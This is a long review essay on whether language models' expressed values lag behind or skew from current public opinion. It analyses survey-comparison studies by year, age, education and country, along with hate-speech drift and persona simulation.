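The same error can count as lag or skew, depending on how the groups are defined. Suppose nobody changes their mind, and opinion shifts only through cohort replacement. If the groups are age bands, support among people under 30 rises because new people keep entering the band, and the formula counts the error as lag. If the groups are birth years, no group's opinion changes, so *r* is zero and the whole error counts as skew. The skew arises because the text has too many authors who have since died and too few who have just begun to write. A researcher therefore has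 to define the groups the same way for the authors, the public and the survey trends.

### What would separate them

Results from many questions can separate the two errors, provided surveys report opinion by group and by year. With two groups that change at the same rate, the formula becomes:

error = *d* × (young support − old support) − *A* × *r*

Here *d* is the amount by which young people's share of authors exceeds their share of the public. Suppose the young are 20 points more supportive than the old on two questions. On one, support rises by 1 point a year and the model's error is zero, so 20*d* − *A* = 0. On the other, support falls by 1 point a year and the error is 12 points, so 20*d* + *A* = 12. The only solution is *d* = 0.3 and *A* = 6, the same values as in the invented cases.

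Real answers are noisy, so a researcher would need dozens of questions to find the amounts of lag and skew that best fit the answers. Groups whose opinions change at different rates would each need their own trend. The method also fails if the age gap is always widest where opinion is rising fastest, which is plausible because young people often lead a change. The most useful questions are those where the young are far more supportive than the old but neither group has changed its opinion for decades, so the error is all skew, and those where the groups have always agreed but have changed their opinions together, so the error is all lag.

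A more direct approach would be to label each document in a corpus with its date and its author's age group, though most web pages lack reliable dates and don't give their authors' ages. A researcher could then train four small models, one for each combination of old or new text and young or age-balanced authors, and give them the same post-training. Comparing their answers would measure the effect of lag, the effect of skew, and any effect that occurs only when both are present.

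### Do models average at all?

The main objection to this arithmetic is that a language model doesn't blend its authors into one average person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters. To continue a web forum debate, for example, it has to predict what each participant would write. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, an average over authors doesn't describe any character the model would play.

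Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea about pretraining into mathematical form. For a given context, the probability of an answer is:

sum over kinds of speaker of (probability of that speaker in this context) × (probability that such a speaker gives the answer)

This is still a weighted average, but the weights change with the context. In the first invented case, a prompt written in teenage slang might raise the weight of the young from 60 to 90 percent, and the model would give 72 percent support. A prompt in the style of a parish newsletter might lower that weight to 10 percent, and support would be 56 percent. The formula for lag and skew applies when the prompt gives no clue about the speaker, so the weights stay close to each group's share of the text.

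Kang and colleagues also compared seven open base models with their post-trained versions on real conversations. People's next messages were about as predictable for the base models as the models' own output, but much less predictable for the post-trained versions. This is good evidence that base models preserve the variety of their training text, though it concerns conversation in general and not values. It does not show that base models match the public. Kang and colleagues derive a match to the true range of human speech only by assuming that the corpus is representative, and lag and skew make it unrepresentative.

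Telling a model the current year seems to do little to reduce the lag, though in principle it could help a model that can represent many years. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year of the latest survey hardly changed models' estimates of national values, but they caution that the models might still contain the relevant information in a form that a simple instruction doesn't bring out. Saha and colleagues also found little overall benefit from naming a year. Both studies tested models' predictions of people's opinions, so they don't show whether naming a date would change a model's own stance.

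Post-training is a more serious problem for the arithmetic, because it pushes a model towards one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. It chose the more likely one all 200 times, although it gave the probabilities correctly when asked to describe them. In one family of open models, the mismatch between requested and actual probabilities grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

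If a model always gives the most common answer in its text, an error of a few points usually has no effect, but near 50 percent it can reverse the answer. In the second invented case, 60 and 67.2 percent are both majorities in favour, so the error doesn't change the model's answer. If 47 percent of the public were in favour but 53 percent of the text was, the model would give the minority view every time. In the third case, the text has majorities in favour among both young women and young men. A model answering as either would support the practice, although most young men now oppose it, and the gap between the two groups would shrink from 16 points to zero.

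But a model that always gives the same answer may not give the most common one. Zhang and colleagues asked about trust in people of other nationalities, and 54 percent of real respondents trusted them "somewhat". Nearly all of the trained models always answered "Do not trust very much", an option near the middle of the scale. *SimBench (2025)*, a test of how well models simulate people's answers, found that post-training improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided. On a yes-or-no question, the shift from better to worse corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. Many contested moral questions divide people more evenly than that.

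Post-training can also determine which historical period a model's answers reflect. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the early 1880s. The average age of the corpus would not have predicted that answer.

The objection therefore rules out using the formula to predict a finished model's stance to within a few points, but it does not make the corpus's authors irrelevant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* sets out the hypothesis that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers and that the assistant inherits their values. If so, the makeup of the corpus still affects which values are available and how easily post-training can bring them out.

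The same arithmetic applies to raters, who have their own age mix and whose ratings have their own dates. Suppose three quarters of the raters in the first invented case, where lag and skew cancelled in the text, are young, and the ratings are one year old. Skew among the raters adds 9 points and lag subtracts only 1. A model whose stance came entirely from these ratings would be 8 points too high, even though its pretraining text matched the public exactly.

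## Which year's values do models express?

Researchers have begun to compare models' answers with surveys from several years to see which year fits best. In three large comparisons, the newest survey was the best fit more often than any other, though sometimes by a small margin. In one, models' answers also trailed the latest survey by 4.5 to 7 years on average, but random error could produce much of that gap. Researchers didn't ask models for their own opinions in any of the three, so little is known about which year's values models express when asked what they think.

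### What researchers asked the models

Two studies measure the opinions that models predict people in a given country hold. Daryani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus estimate how adults in a named country would answer ten World Values Survey questions, on subjects such as national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified. They then used each model's estimates to plot the countries on the map of values they had used to track the countries themselves. Saha and colleagues asked six models what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer to 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme.

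Liu, Kaneko and Chu told the model to answer from its "understanding of how humans may respond", without naming a country or year. The answers are harder to classify because they are neither the model's own stated stance nor the predicted opinion of a specific population.

A model's idea of people in general may differ from the world average. When Daryani and colleagues described the people only as "a population of adults", the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the average country's real position, farther than the centre of the map, which is 0.40 units away. GPT-5.5's answer for these adults was closest to its answers for Argentina, Uruguay and the United States.

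### Which survey year fits best?

Liu and colleagues found that both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the newest wave of the World Values Survey, based on 75 questions asked in each of its last three waves (2005 to 2009, 2010 to 2014 and 2017 to 2022). Whether present-day raters or newer web text caused the match remains untested. One way to test the raters' influence would be to compare a base model with its post-trained version, since raters could only have affected the post-trained one.

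The choice of countries weakens the result. For each country, Liu and colleagues calculated how well the average answers of everyone surveyed matched that country, and kept the country only if the model's score was within 0.02 of this benchmark. This excluded most countries, leaving six for GPT-5 (Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay) and seven for DeepSeek-R1, with none from Africa, the Middle East or South Asia.

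Liu and colleagues used the newest wave to make this selection, so the comparison favours that wave. Similarly, if a teacher picked the pupils with the best final exam results, those pupils would probably have done less well in earlier exams. The selection may also explain why scores varied least between countries in the newest wave, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that models cover recent opinion better.

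Daryani and colleagues selected the 36 countries whose values had moved noticeably since about 1999, regardless of how well the models matched them. They prompted each model without giving a year and found which survey was closest to its answer. Averaged over all 36 countries, every model was closest to the newest survey. Gemini's average distance was 0.155 units to the newest survey and 0.186 to the one before. Claude's two distances were almost equal, at 0.180 and 0.184.

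The results were less consistent for individual countries. The newest survey was the closest match to Claude for 36 percent of countries, to GPT for 42 percent, to Gemini for 56 percent and to Qwen for 58 percent. Daryani and colleagues found that the closest survey was, on average, 4.5 years older than the newest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude.

Saha and colleagues ran a similar test one question at a time. When the prompt gave no year, the models' predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model, and to the oldest in 37 to 38 percent. They conclude that predictions made without a specified year do not necessarily reflect the most recent attitudes.

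### How much lag would chance produce?

This lag can never be negative, because a model can't be matched to a survey later than the newest one. An error that makes a model's answer look too old adds several years to the lag, while an equally large error in the other direction gives a lag of zero. The average is therefore above zero unless the newest survey is the closest match for every country. Daryani and colleagues report that all four confidence intervals exclude zero, but almost any imperfect model would produce that result.

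If a survey were picked at random for each country, it would lag the newest one by 1.19 waves on average, because 22 of the 36 countries had three waves (an average lag of 1) and 14 had four (an average lag of 1.5). The pick would be the newest survey 30 percent of the time. The average lag in years would be about 8, based on the survey dates of 28 of the countries. The models' lags are shorter, at 0.67 to 0.97 waves, or 4.5 to 7 years, so the models contain some information about recent values.

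An up-to-date model that makes random errors is a more interesting comparison. Suppose that each country moves in a straight line and covers the same distance, or step, between one survey and the next. The model knows the latest position, but its answer misses by a random amount in either direction along the line. With the same mix of 22 and 14 countries, the results would be:

| Case | Average lag (waves) | Newest survey closest (%) |
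|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date model, typical error of one step | 0.38 | 69 |
| Up-to-date model, typical error of two steps | 0.67 | 60 |
| Survey picked at random | 1.19 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.67 | 56 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.69 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.97 | 36 |

Gemini and Qwen look much like an up-to-date model with errors of about two steps. Errors that large are realistic, at least for slow-moving countries. The four models misplaced countries by 0.15 to 0.24 units on average, while the slowest countries that counted as moving shifted only about 0.13 units in a decade.

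GPT and Claude are harder to explain this way. If a country's values followed a straight path, an up-to-date model with errors equally likely in both directions would be closest to the newest survey at least half the time, or in at least 18 of 36 cases. The actual counts were 15 and 13. Bad luck or bends in the countries' real paths could explain the difference. Both models may lag, but the data don't establish that either does.

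Saha and colleagues found that the undated predictions of Llama-3.3-70B favour the newest survey only slightly more than random choice would. For questions with two survey years, the newest was the closest match in 54.6 percent of cases, against 50 percent by chance. For questions with three or more, it was the closest in 36.3 percent, against 30.9 percent by chance. Earlier years account for more than half of the matches mainly because there are more of them.

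The direction of the models' errors is also evidence against a simple lag. Nearly every country in the study by Daryani and colleagues had moved towards more secular values and towards self-expression, which includes tolerance of homosexuality, trust in other people and willingness to sign petitions. A model that reflected older values should therefore place countries too close to the traditional end and too low on self-expression. Claude, GPT and Gemini did place them slightly too close to the traditional end, by about 0.05 units. But Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them 0.04 to 0.12 units too high on self-expression, and Gemini was right on average.

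On average, Qwen put countries too far forward on both axes, yet its measured lag was still 4.7 years. If the text, the raters or the developer's rules favoured more liberal views than the public's, one would expect the model to be ahead of the public on self-expression. Daryani and colleagues did not try to separate such skew from lag.

The latest survey for these countries dates from between 2017 and 2023, most often from about 2018. If a model really was 4.5 to 7 years behind a 2018 survey, it would be 12 to 15 years behind today. But if opinion in a country has moved back toward earlier views since 2018, an up-to-date model could match an earlier survey and be counted as out of date. For example, a model that accurately reflected today's reduced American support for same-sex marriage would match a survey from the years when support was still rising.

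Later surveys would reduce this problem. The World Values Survey had not released its eighth wave when Saha and colleagues wrote their paper. With that wave, researchers could repeat the test on the same models and see whether answers that seem ahead of the seventh wave are closer to the eighth.

### Do models know how values have changed?

Daryani and colleagues tested whether models adjust their answers to a particular year by naming the year of each survey in the prompt and comparing the change in a model's answers for each country with the real change in opinion. For the ten countries where opinion had moved consistently in one direction, the typical change was 45 percent of the real one for Claude, 56 percent for Gemini, 58 percent for GPT and 68 percent for Qwen. For the four countries where opinion had hardly moved, all four models produced slightly too much change.

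The models usually got the broad direction right. For 83 to 92 percent of countries, the angle between the model's overall movement and the real one was less than 90 degrees. But a model could do well on this measure by assuming that every society becomes more secular and tolerant over time. To rule that out, Daryani and colleagues did the following:

1. They split each path into steps from one survey to the next.
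2. They scored how closely each of the model's steps pointed in the same direction as the real step, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical.
3. They shuffled the model's steps between periods and scored them again.
4. They subtracted the shuffled score from the original one. A result near zero means that the model's answers contain no information about when the change happened.

The difference was 0.12 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude, 0.05 for GPT and zero for Qwen. Only Gemini's result held up in every version of the test. Qwen moved countries the furthest but showed no sign of distinguishing one period from another, which suggests that it applied a general trend.

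Countries whose values changed direction are a good test, because a model that followed only a general trend would get them wrong. Daryani and colleagues had seven candidates but dropped Vietnam because its path didn't bend when they measured values with a different index. That left six countries and four models, or 24 cases. The model's path turned sharply at the right survey in seven cases, but it also covered at least half the real distance in only four of them. These were Japan for both Claude and GPT, Indonesia for GPT and Jordan for Gemini. Claude's path for Zimbabwe reversed at the right time but covered only 19 percent of the real distance.

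Saha and colleagues also found that models tend to underestimate change. For each pair of surveys, they gave the models two prompts that were identical except for the year. They first dropped the quarter of country and question combinations on which each model's undated prediction was furthest from every survey, so that poor predictions about a country in general would not be counted as a failure to track change. In 80 to 87 percent of the remaining pairs where opinion had shifted, both predictions were closer to the real answers from the same one of the two years. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9 to 15 percent.

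Models captured a smaller share of larger shifts in opinion. When opinion had moved by at least 0.20 on the study's scale (a net 20 percent of people changing their answer to a yes-or-no question), the typical predicted change was between 26 and 40 percent of the real one. These figures exclude cases where the model gave the same prediction for both years, which happened in 10 to 33 percent of shifts this large.

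Models may predict small changes in opinion for reasons other than old training text. A sensible forecaster who isn't sure how far opinion has moved will guess something between no change and a large one, and those guesses will look too cautious if we later check them only against the largest real shifts. The same reasoning applies to the shortfalls in the study by Daryani and colleagues. It doesn't explain a prediction that is identical for 1996 and 2018, but it means that predicting 45 percent of the real movement doesn't show that a model is 55 percent out of date.

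Accuracy varied much more by topic than by model. For shifts of at least 0.10, when a model's two predictions differed, they moved in the right direction in 94 percent of cases on family and 82 percent on people's priorities in life. On democracy, inequality and work, the figure was 45 to 52 percent, about the same as chance. The models also left their predictions unchanged for 34 to 51 percent of the large shifts on these three topics, so they got the direction right for only about a quarter to a third of all large shifts there.

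One likely reason is that attitudes to family life have become more liberal in many countries, so a general rule works well. Views on democracy and inequality depend more on what has happened in each country and can shift in either direction.

How well models know each topic doesn't explain the contrast. When opinion had stayed the same, models predicted views on democracy accurately for both years in 71 percent of cases, one of the best results among the World Values Survey topics. When opinion had shifted a lot, they did so in 17 percent, the worst result. Similarly, models were about equally accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa when opinion was stable. After large shifts, they were accurate for both years in 35 percent of Western cases but only 16 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. A test that uses a single survey year would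 miss these differences.

### Does it help to name a year?

If a model had learned up-to-date opinions but gave old ones by default, adding "in 2026" to the prompt might produce the newer ones. Daryani and colleagues compared prompts that named only the country with prompts that also gave the year of its latest survey. Adding the year changed the typical distance from the survey by less than 0.01 units for every model, while the remaining error was 0.15 to 0.23 units. This result is unsurprising if the models already assumed that undated questions were about the present.

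Saha and colleagues also tried naming older years. Overall, naming the year improved 20 to 44 percent of predictions, worsened a similar share, and left many unchanged. For GPT-4o, half of the predictions for the newer year were identical to those made without a year. Naming a year slightly increased the average error where opinion had changed little, perhaps because it led models to predict a change that had not happened.

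When opinion had shifted by 0.20 or more, naming the older year reduced the average error by 0.03 to 0.05 for all six models, a small improvement relative to the shift. Naming the newer year made almost no difference. The effect of naming the older year also varied by topic. Across all large shifts, it reduced the error by 0.04 on family but increased it by 0.01 on inequality.

A date in the prompt can shift a model's estimate of a population's opinions slightly toward an earlier year, but hardly toward a later one. A date can have more effect on factual answers. In Phan and Nguyen's test, a date in the question was enough to make some models use Vietnam's new provinces. But each Vietnamese address has one correct province on a given date, whereas a model would have to infer a population's opinions from many texts that disagree.

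Giving a model access to current web pages doesn't reliably correct its estimates either. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined models' daily predictions of how voters would rate the two main candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. All nine versions of the models that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was above 80 percent. Versions with web search were not consistently more accurate.

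The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts asked about exit polls after the election and the real polls took place before it, but this timing difference can't explain a gap of 30 points or more. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions, so the models seem to have leaned towards one candidate. More recent information might not correct that lean.

### Training on text from a single period

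Comparing finished models with old surveys can't show what caused a match. The direct test is to train otherwise identical models on text from different periods. Thomas and colleagues did this with web pages, but they measured only how well the models predicted text.

Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, came closer to testing values. They used TimeLMs, a series of small models that share a starting point. Its developers trained the first on tweets up to the end of 2019 and then made a new version every three months with more recent tweets. Zhou and colleagues tested the versions from March 2020 to September 2022 on pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. A score of 50 means no overall preference, and a higher score means the model favours the stereotypes.

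The overall scores barely changed from one version to another. They averaged 57 on a test called StereoSet, typically varying by about 1 point, and 46 on another test, CrowS-Pairs, typically varying by 1.4 points. Scores for some kinds of stereotype varied more. The StereoSet score for religion rose from 51 to 63 in two years, and CrowS-Pairs scores for sexual orientation typically varied by about 5 points.

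These results show that a model's associations can change when its developer adds a few months of new text, but they are weak evidence of a change in society. On religion, the models favoured stereotypes on one test, with an average score of 56, but not on the other, where the average was 43. Zhou and colleagues also had only one model for each date, so they could not tell how much the scores would vary between two models trained on the same tweets.

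The overall scores may have stayed stable because stereotypes on Twitter changed little in two years, or because a few months of tweets were too little to alter what the models had learned before. Comparing TimeLMs can't show which explanation is right, because every version was also trained on the earlier text. Comparing models trained from scratch on separate periods could. But a model trained only on text from 2012 would only show that a model can learn that year's values. To learn how old text in an ordinary corpus affects a model, a researcher would also have to vary the share of old text in the training data, for example from 10 to 50 percent, and give each model the same post-training.

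### Changing insults

Models also apply values when they judge what people write, and those judgements can go out of date when language changes. "Gammon" used to mean only ham but became a British political insult. A model that learned mostly from older text might not recognise the insult, even if it judged the insults it did recognise as harshly as anyone would.

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 language models and moderation tools on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that people had labelled as hateful or not. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses hateful posts or wrongly flags other posts. Most models were worse at identifying hateful posts from the later years. GPT-4o performed best overall, but its score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that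 models rely too much on older associations between words.

A change in the mix of posts could explain most of GPT-4o's decline. One model in the test, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it simply called every post harmless, its F1 score for harmless posts depends only on their share, *p*:

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Its scores of 0.67 for 2017 and 0.83 for 2022 then imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50 to 29 percent. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up a larger part of what a model flags, so its F1 score for hateful posts falls even if it is no worse at judging any single post. If GPT-4o had kept the same error rates it had on posts from 2017, its score would have fallen to about 0.63 on posts from 2022. Changes in language, or in what people regard as hateful, would have to account for only the remaining 0.03 of the drop.

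A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling", chosen to leave the meaning unchanged. A model's moral judgement of each sentence should then stay the same, but six of the 20 models changed their judgement for more than 10 percent of the sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo did so for 15 percent and GPT-4o for 9 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether training on more recent text would prevent these changes.

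Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in these two experiments with their rankings on four standard hate speech tests that ignore dates. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, which they interpret as a clear mismatch. However, all eight confidence intervals include zero, and several are wide enough to include a moderate positive correlation. Scores on standard tests may be a poor guide to how a model handles newer language, but 20 models are too few to be sure.

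## Which age and education groups do models agree with?

Comparing a model's answers with survey results broken down by age, education or income can show which groups of people alive today its answers most resemble. Recent commercial models give answers slightly closer to those of educated people than to those of less educated people. Early studies also found that models' answers were closer to those of young people than to those of old people, but recent models differ from one another on this.

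### The first comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every model differed more from the public as a whole than any of these groups did. All nine models had low agreement with some groups, including people aged 65 and over, the widowed and those who often attend religious services.

The base models came closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, wealthy and well educated. The opinion alignment scores of two OpenAI models show how large the differences were:

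| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model agreed less with every group in the table, but its scores were lower by 0.05 for liberals and by 0.11 for the poorest and the very conservative. The untuned model scored 0.024 higher for the poorest than for the richest, while the tuned model scored 0.016 higher for the richest. AI21's tuned model still agreed most with people on low incomes, so human feedback does not always move a model towards the wealthy.

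OpenAI's tuned models agreed most with groups that resembled the raters the company had described in public. Santurkar and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. Which groups the models agreed with also varied by topic, and text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, studied age in more detail with six models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They worked as follows:

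1. They put 249 World Values Survey questions in 13 categories to each model, using eight versions of each prompt, and averaged the answers.
2. They averaged people's answers for six age groups in each of 62 countries.
3. For each category, they condensed the answers of every group and model into three numbers.
4. They ranked a country's six age groups by their distance from the model and fitted a straight line through the ranks. A rising line meant that the model was closest to the young.

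In the United States and China, models were closer to the young in most categories, though not on happiness and well-being. The pattern was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Of the 78 combinations of model and category, 46 showed a statistically significant trend in one direction or the other, by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). Only ethical values and perceptions of security showed a significant trend for all six models.

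Ranks don't measure the size of a gap. If each age group were only slightly further from the model than the one before, the line would rise as steeply as if the groups were far apart. A model can also be closest to the young without resembling them. If people's acceptance of divorce falls steadily with age, and a model is more accepting than any age group, the youngest group will rank as closest to it and the oldest as furthest. Liu and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT was far from all six groups, and say they claim only which way the model leans.

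### Could random answers produce the same pattern?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, proposed a simpler explanation for much of the early evidence. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, employment and health insurance. Their argument has four steps:

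1. Models favour certain answer labels, especially "A", whatever the question. Simply reversing the options for a person's sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent mostly women or mostly men.
2. To remove this bias, one can put the options in many different orders and average the results. The base models then divided their answers almost evenly among the options on every question.
3. An even split is always closest to the group whose own answers are most evenly spread.
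4. A group's agreement with a model may therefore depend on how much its members disagree with one another, and not on who wrote the training text.

Suppose that younger adults split 30/25/25/20 percent over four ordered options and people over 65 split 60/25/10/5. A model that chose at random would split 25/25/25/25, so its opinion alignment score would be 0.95 with the younger adults and 0.70 with the older ones, although it had no opinion.

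The Pew polls in OpinionQA fit this explanation well. People aged 65 and over have the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers of any marital group. Low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whom the base models had seemed to favour, have the most evenly spread answers within their categories.

Tuned models answered a little less evenly, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Three of the larger models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, did not fit the pattern on the Pew polls when the options were in their original order. These three had used the most computing power in pretraining of the models tested, so the objection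 may matter less for today's much larger models.

The objection is also less convincing for OpenAI's tuned models. Text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 99 percent, far from an even split, and Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still suggest that biases towards certain labels could have caused the apparent shift towards liberal and educated people. The objection is strongest against the base models' apparent preference for poorer people and against the low scores of the over-65s.

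In newer models, the age gap on OpinionQA is often small. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had five models write out percentages for each answer and scored their alignment from 0 to 100. The average was 85.1 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those aged 65 and over. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude 3.5, the best model, and 6.8 for the small OLMo-2-7B. These scores mostly reflect how well models predict opinions, so they mainly suggest that better models describe older and younger Americans almost equally well.

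### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the most thorough test of current models' stated stances. It used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. It tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and the researchers took its most common answer. They compared this single answer with each respondent's:

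score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / (number of options)

On a five-point question, an identical answer scores 1 and a neighbouring one scores 0.8. Each person's score is the average over questions, and each group's score is the average over its members. These scores are not comparable with OpinionQA scores, which come from comparing two whole sets of percentages.

Agreement rose with education and jumped noticeably between people with a master's degree and those with a doctorate. It also rose with income and was higher among white-collar workers and people interested in politics. More religious people agreed less with the models, and women agreed slightly more than men.

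These differences are small. The table converts each one into the number of answers, out of 45, that would be one step apart on a five-point scale. The conversion is approximate, because the real questions have between 5 and 11 options.

| Comparison | Difference in score | One-step differences in 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 2 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 9 |
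| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 11 |
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 20 |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring models | 0.164 | 37 |

Even the most and least comfortable households differ by only about one step for every five questions. The choice of model makes a much larger difference than membership of any social group. A high overall score does not necessarily mean that a model represents people well. Mistral Large often chose the middle of the scale, which on a five-point question is at most two steps from any answer.

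Average agreement with the models was lowest for the youngest and oldest generations. This average combines opposite patterns, and whether young or old people agreed more with a model depended mainly on the model. People who spent the most time online had relatively high agreement scores, as one would expect if they had written more of the training text, but so did people who spent the least time online.

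One version of the random-answer objection is that people who avoid the ends of a scale will seem to agree with any model that tends to answer near the middle. Wightman and colleagues also tested this, by calculating how each group would score against an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. The resulting pattern differed too much from the real one to explain the main findings, though it could account for part of some groups' scores, especially with Mistral Large and one of the Claude models.

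For most models, a person's country alone explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation in individual scores, about as much as all 15 social variables together. Country and social variables combined explained 28 to 43 percent, depending on the model. Most of the variation is therefore between people who share a country and a similar background.

Reweighting the countries to have the same social makeup left their averages almost as far apart, so differences in makeup explain little of the gap between them. But country mattered much less for most models on 21 questions about personal values, such as whether it is important to be rich. It seems to matter more for opinions on public issues, perhaps because these depend on a country's politics and media.

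The choice of questions probably also affects the differences between social groups. Eleven of the survey's 53 items concern gender equality or the rights of gay and lesbian people, and most models either supported equality or refused to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that this may explain why religious people scored lower. They also dropped eight items that at least one model refused every time, including one on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Agreement with some groups might have been quite different if the models had answered these items.

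### Are current models "educated" and "young"?

Other research supports the finding on education. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' judgments of what counts as reasonable in law were closer to those of people with at least a bachelor's degree. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), every model predicted the political preferences of college-educated participants more accurately than those of others.

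The evidence on base models is less consistent. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) measured how far models' predictions were from American groups' actual survey answers. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the error was 0.137 for college graduates and 0.180 for people who had not finished high school. Two smaller base models showed almost no difference, and a third predicted the less educated group slightly better. Surveys also measure that group's answers less precisely, which adds to the error in predicting them.

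It therefore remains unclear whether educated authors cause the lean. Santurkar's base models seemed closer to people with less education, the opposite of what one would expect from text by educated authors, but near-random answers could have produced that result. Post-training can create a lean towards a group. In 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues, a Llama model's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on whether it was trained on answers typical of Republicans, Democrats or a mixture. Smaller models trained on such a model's outputs acquired its lean even when the outputs included no opinion questions. A lean towards graduates could spread between models in the same way without any developer choosing it.

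The evidence on age is mixed. Models in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* were closer to people aged 45 and over than to younger adults. Three small models in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* predicted younger people's preferences slightly better. The European study found no common direction among its ten recent models. On average, current models lean slightly toward the views of educated people, but only some lean toward those of young people.

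### Young men, young women and political parties

Surveys from a single year cannot show how well models track groups whose views are diverging. The gap between young men and young women is one example. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) found that women aged 18 to 29 were more socially liberal than men the same age in 79 percent of 123 countries. Among people over 65, the same was true in only 59 percent of countries, and the typical gap was less than half as large. In 26 countries, including Denmark and the United Kingdom, young women were more conservative than young men. Because the study has only one survey per country, it cannot show whether young people's views are diverging or the gap closes as they age.

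No published study appears to have compared models' own stances with those of young men and young women separately, or tracked this over several years. The European study offers indirect evidence. For nearly all the models, a statistical method that considers combinations of age and sex predicted agreement only slightly better than one that treats them separately. The improvement should have been much larger if models agreed unusually well with young women or unusually badly with young men. But agreement was averaged over 45 questions, so a gap limited to a few of them, such as those on feminism, would hardly affect the score.

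Researchers have compared models with Democrats and Republicans at one point in time, but they seem not to have tested whether a model's agreement with each party changes as the parties move apart. Models also differ from one another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models pretend to be American voters and found that xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average.

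### Answering as a member of a group

Much more research covers how models answer when a user asks them to respond as a member of a group. Their answers often make the group's members too similar, and can either exaggerate or erase the differences between groups. A simple calculation shows how always giving a group's most common answer can cause all of these errors.

Suppose two parties are the same size, and 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a policy. Party then explains 4 percent of the variation in people's answers. If a model always gives each party's most common answer, every simulated Democrat supports the policy and every simulated Republican opposes it, so party explains 100 percent of the variation. If real support is instead 80 percent among Democrats and 60 percent among Republicans, all the simulated people support the policy and the 20-point gap disappears.

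Models commonly seem to exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models play respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers. The models made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and the more capable models did no better. The models also predicted individual Americans' answers no better than a table of the most common answers for people with the same characteristics.

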